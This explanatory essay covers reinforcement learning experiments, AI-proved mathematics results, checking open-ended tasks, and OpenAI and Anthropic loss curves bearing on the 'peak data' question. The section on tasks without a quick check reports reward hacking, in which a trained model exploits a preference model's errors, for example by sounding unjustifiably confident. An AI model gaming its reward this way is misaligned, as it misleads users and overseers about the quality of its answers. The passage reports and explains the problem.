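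The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems this hard within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine several rules in one step, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The pretraining text contained the rules but no examples of these shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model only on copies of its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but soon levelled off, because successful attempts often contain invalid steps and the model copied those as well. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, where invalid steps were more common, and so made those steps less likely. The shortcuts emerged only if the pretraining text contained runs of consecutive reducing steps. About the same number scattered through the text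 didn't work.

A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, again within 16 attempts. It also applied a simplification that the training had never demonstrated or required, and got it right in seven of nine circuits.

These tasks are artificial, and the models failed at first partly because they ran out of space. With more space, they could in principle have applied the rules one at a time. They learned a shorter route built from known steps, but much human expertise also consists of such shortcuts.

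New abilities are also harder to distinguish from more reliable ones when problems are long. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. The model could already do every step, but anyone testing it with 1,024 attempts before and after training would conclude that it had gained a new ability.

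Cai and colleagues tried to address the problem of questions on which every attempt fails. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which the model first studied about 20 of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of the model's ability, then practised on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above that of the base models. Some of the improvement came from the teacher, so the result is better evidence for combining examples with practice than for practice alone.

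Short training on small models seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable. Longer training can build new procedures out of steps the model learned in pretraining. None of these experiments used a model close in size to the largest, so the best evidence about the largest models is what they have produced.

### Mathematics that was in no corpus

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August with ten more results, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about when certain algebraic objects determine the groups they come from.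 The tokens for finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. The model also wrote a version of each proof that a computer can check. Mathematicians have since built on the May result, and one follow-up paper disproves another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

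These proofs can't be memorised answers, because nobody had found them before. An earlier test, First Proof, had already made memorisation unlikely. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in February, mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research that had never appeared on the internet. OpenAI judged that at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct.

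The results show that a model can do better than it could by imitating people, at least in mathematics. They don't show that it needed information from outside the corpus, since theorems follow from axioms found in textbooks. They also can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because OpenAI has disclosed little about the training.

The August announcement doesn't mention training. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI tried many prompts for the unit distance problem or specialised the model for it. It also reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5, a public model, though how he did so isn't fully known either. According to an outside comment in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the model reached the result by reasoning in text,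 without the elaborate supporting software that similar projects had used.

OpenAI has said a little more about an earlier model, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, its researcher Alexander Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". The latter means letting the model reason longer before it answers. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that the team used reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks rather than formal proof software. The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's design, training data or costs.

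Reinforcement learning therefore probably contributed a lot to the 2026 results, though better pretraining may have too. OpenAI could test this by running pass@k on these problems with the base model, since a computer can check many of the proofs. If the base model found some of the proofs in 10,000 attempts, that would support Yue and colleagues' view even for frontier models.

### When there is no quick check

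A program can check a number's factors in a fraction of a second, but no program can reliably judge the quality of a eulogy. For tasks like writing a eulogy, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward. The first model may then learn to exploit the second one's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the second model slightly favours confident answers, training will make the first model sound more confident whether or not the confidence is justified. DeepSeek found that training for longer on such preference scores could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

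DeepSeek's scores at different stages show how uneven the benefits were. In the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard tests, another model judges which answers people would prefer.

| Reinforcement learning stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, mainly reasoning tasks | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| Final stage, with preference scores added | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

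Practice at checkable problems did little to make people more likely to prefer a model's answers, and rewarding preferred answers did little to improve its mathematics. The large gains in the bottom row may overstate how much better the answers became, because the tests resemble the reward.

Mathematical proofs used to be awkward to check as well. OpenAI first thought that its answer to the second First Proof problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. By October, according to the Xena Project, about 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. Better checking can therefore bring more tasks within reach of this kind of training, but most writing has no definite standard to meet, as a proof does. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that the tasks people want help with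 are often like this. An answer may be mostly right with a few errors, or right but badly put.

Other tasks can be checked reliably, but only slowly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering in early 2025 because each evaluation was slow, and R1 improved little on such tasks. Models have since become far better at software, so delays of minutes or hours don't necessarily prevent this kind of learning. Delays of months are harder to deal with. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had been a laboratory experiment lasting a day, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed almost 15 years. Simulations are quicker, but a model trained in one learns about the simulation, including whatever its designers got wrong. The same trade-off applies to training robots.

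In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. We would expect such a gap if developers train models most heavily on tasks whose results are easy to check. Some of the skill may carry over to open-ended tasks, since careful reasoning helps with legal arguments as well as proofs. But if a model practises planning a city's bus routes, feedback on the plan won't come until people have ridden the buses for a while, and by then much else in the city will have changed.

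## Has the shortage of human text slowed AI progress?

Some people who build language models thought a shortage of text might slow progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once put the chance that AI would stagnate for lack of data at 10 per cent. But in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, told NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that pretraining as people knew it would end because developers had reached "peak data". He said that computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel.

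GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, seemed to prove him right. It was the largest model OpenAI had released, and it cost customers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. It scored 36.7 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, scored 87.3 per cent. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for programmers within five months. In a public discussion in April 2025, members of the team that trained it said that data now limited some of their work more than compute did.

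Overall, AI progress didn't slow down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of what models can do, and finds that progress sped up on three of them. The best fit was usually two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models with automatic checks and need little new human text. The fourth, which showed none, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no other tools. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check either.

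These measures combine the effects of pretraining and everything that comes after it. Pretraining could have stalled for lack of text while reinforcement learning kept improving the results. Separating the two requires the base models' loss figures, which developers kept secret until November 2026.

### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures because he wants developers to agree on common safety limits based partly on loss. The table lists some of those figures beside scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one number. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

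| Model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | |

A loss of 0.904 means giving the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent, and 0.761 means about 47 per cent. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the curve, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

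A shortage of text is only one possible reason for the flat stretch, and probably not the main one, though the stretch resembles the slowdown Sutskever described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training.

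OpenAI already had a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, with GPT-4.5. It later released models with higher losses, presumably because they were cheaper to run. Some of the points may not represent separate pretraining runs. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI makes its reasoning models by training existing base models further, which would explain why o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also far cheaper to use than GPT-4, and a chart of loss against release date can't show progress in getting the same loss from a cheaper model. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead.

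OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on average, a model that predicted each character exactly as well as before would have a loss per token of 0.956 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that looks like almost none. The change couldn't explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

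### Why a test on code says little about prose

All these losses are for OpenAI's own code, which is repetitive in ways that prose isn't. A variable named in line 10 will turn up again in line 40, and an open bracket has to close. A model that tracks these patterns better across a long file will have a lower loss, but it won't necessarily write a better eulogy or describe village life in Ethiopia more accurately.

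A developer can also lower the loss on code by training on more code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from deciding how much code to include in the training mix. A shortage of human writing should affect code less than any other kind of text, because a developer can have a model write programs and keep those that pass their tests. The loss on OpenAI's code could have fallen as much as it did even if the loss on Persian newspapers did not change.

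OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. A second company's curve provides a partial check.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent losses for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. 机器之心 lists these values:

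| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Nobody can tell from these numbers which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) states that Anthropic also tests on its own code, so we can learn little about prose from this curve.

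机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, but the change is less dramatic than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from there to the unreleased model, roughly double the earlier rate. The list has no model between February 2025 and April 2026, so it would not show a sudden drop just before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's pretraining kept improving, with one pause of eight months, and its curve shows no sign that developers hit a limit in 2024.

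Kaplan meant to warn against relying on loss alone, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The disappointment over GPT-4.5 was therefore weak evidence about pretraining, because people were comparing it with models that had received a kind of training it lacked. By loss, it was the best base model OpenAI had made.

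### What made the loss fall faster?

Bigger training runs can explain most of the faster fall in loss only if OpenAI had hardly scaled up pretraining before. Under a scaling law with fixed methods, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor in compute would have to rise to at least its seventh power. If the compute in OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing more than 16,000-fold a year. If it had been growing by only 30 per cent a year, it would have had to start growing a little over sixfold.

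*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the date of the bend well. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog of research is used up. There is no sign of that yet, since the unreleased model's loss is another 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

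At Anthropic, better methods seem to have mattered more than larger training runs. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. Kaplan adds that methods have improved so quickly that the compute in a training run is much less informative about a model than its loss. These training totals exclude the compute Anthropic uses for experiments and generating synthetic data.

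We can also use McCandlish's number to estimate roughly how much text these models needed. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 18 trillion tokens, half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. At the ratio DeepSeek chose for V4-Pro, it would need about 100 trillion, or roughly all the good, unique text on the indexed web. So Anthropic could have been anywhere from far below the limit to almost at it.

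Synthetic data could account for part of the fall at both companies, especially on code. Nobody outside can say how large a part. To find out, one would need to know how many unique human tokens went into each model, how many epochs it trained for, and what share of the text was synthetic. OpenAI and Anthropic publish none of these. If GPT-6.2 Astra turned out to have trained on the same human text as GPT-4o, better methods or synthetic text must have made up for the lack of more. If it had five times as much, OpenAI was not short of text in 2024. Either way, "peak data" did not stop pretraining for long, at least where code is concerned. (Sutskever himself had named synthetic data as one possible way forward.)

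Still, progress might have been even faster with more human text. The corrected Chinchilla law suggests that the effect would be modest, but it treats text quality as fixed.

### Better text or better models?

Patel and Han measured how much data quality has mattered. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public corpus from the same year. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Ultra-FineWeb consists of pages from crawls of the whole web that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models using old recipes with new corpora and new recipes with old corpora, with up to 10^19 operations per run.

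They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because they couldn't compare them by loss: a model does better on test text that resembles its own corpus. They also repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise.

At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent. Adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a better corpus helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one.

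The factor of 12 comes from better text, not more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains, so even the smallest corpus had enough text for these models. Part of the gain may be specific to these tests, since people who build filters often judge the filters by scores on similar multiple-choice questions.

Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models. Their largest runs used about a millionth of the compute DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large one can cope with messy text. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to repeat it for dozens of epochs. They write that the most advanced models train on up to 100 times the usual number of tokens per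 parameter, which makes repetition worse.

They also think the experiment undervalues better recipes. Much research on models made large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that don't arise in small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a related point with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might save only 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but three-quarters of it in one 100,000 times larger. So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models, though nobody has published an experiment showing by how much.

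If the result carries over even partly, a shortage of text matters more than the scaling law suggests. Much of developers' progress would have come from finding better text, and repeatedly filtering a fixed supply eventually yields little further gain. Patel and Han write that the main source of pretraining progress would then stall unless synthetic data can extend the corpus, though they see no particular reason to expect this. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that AI systems could take over choosing training text, because the work mostly consists of training models on different mixtures and seeing which does best.
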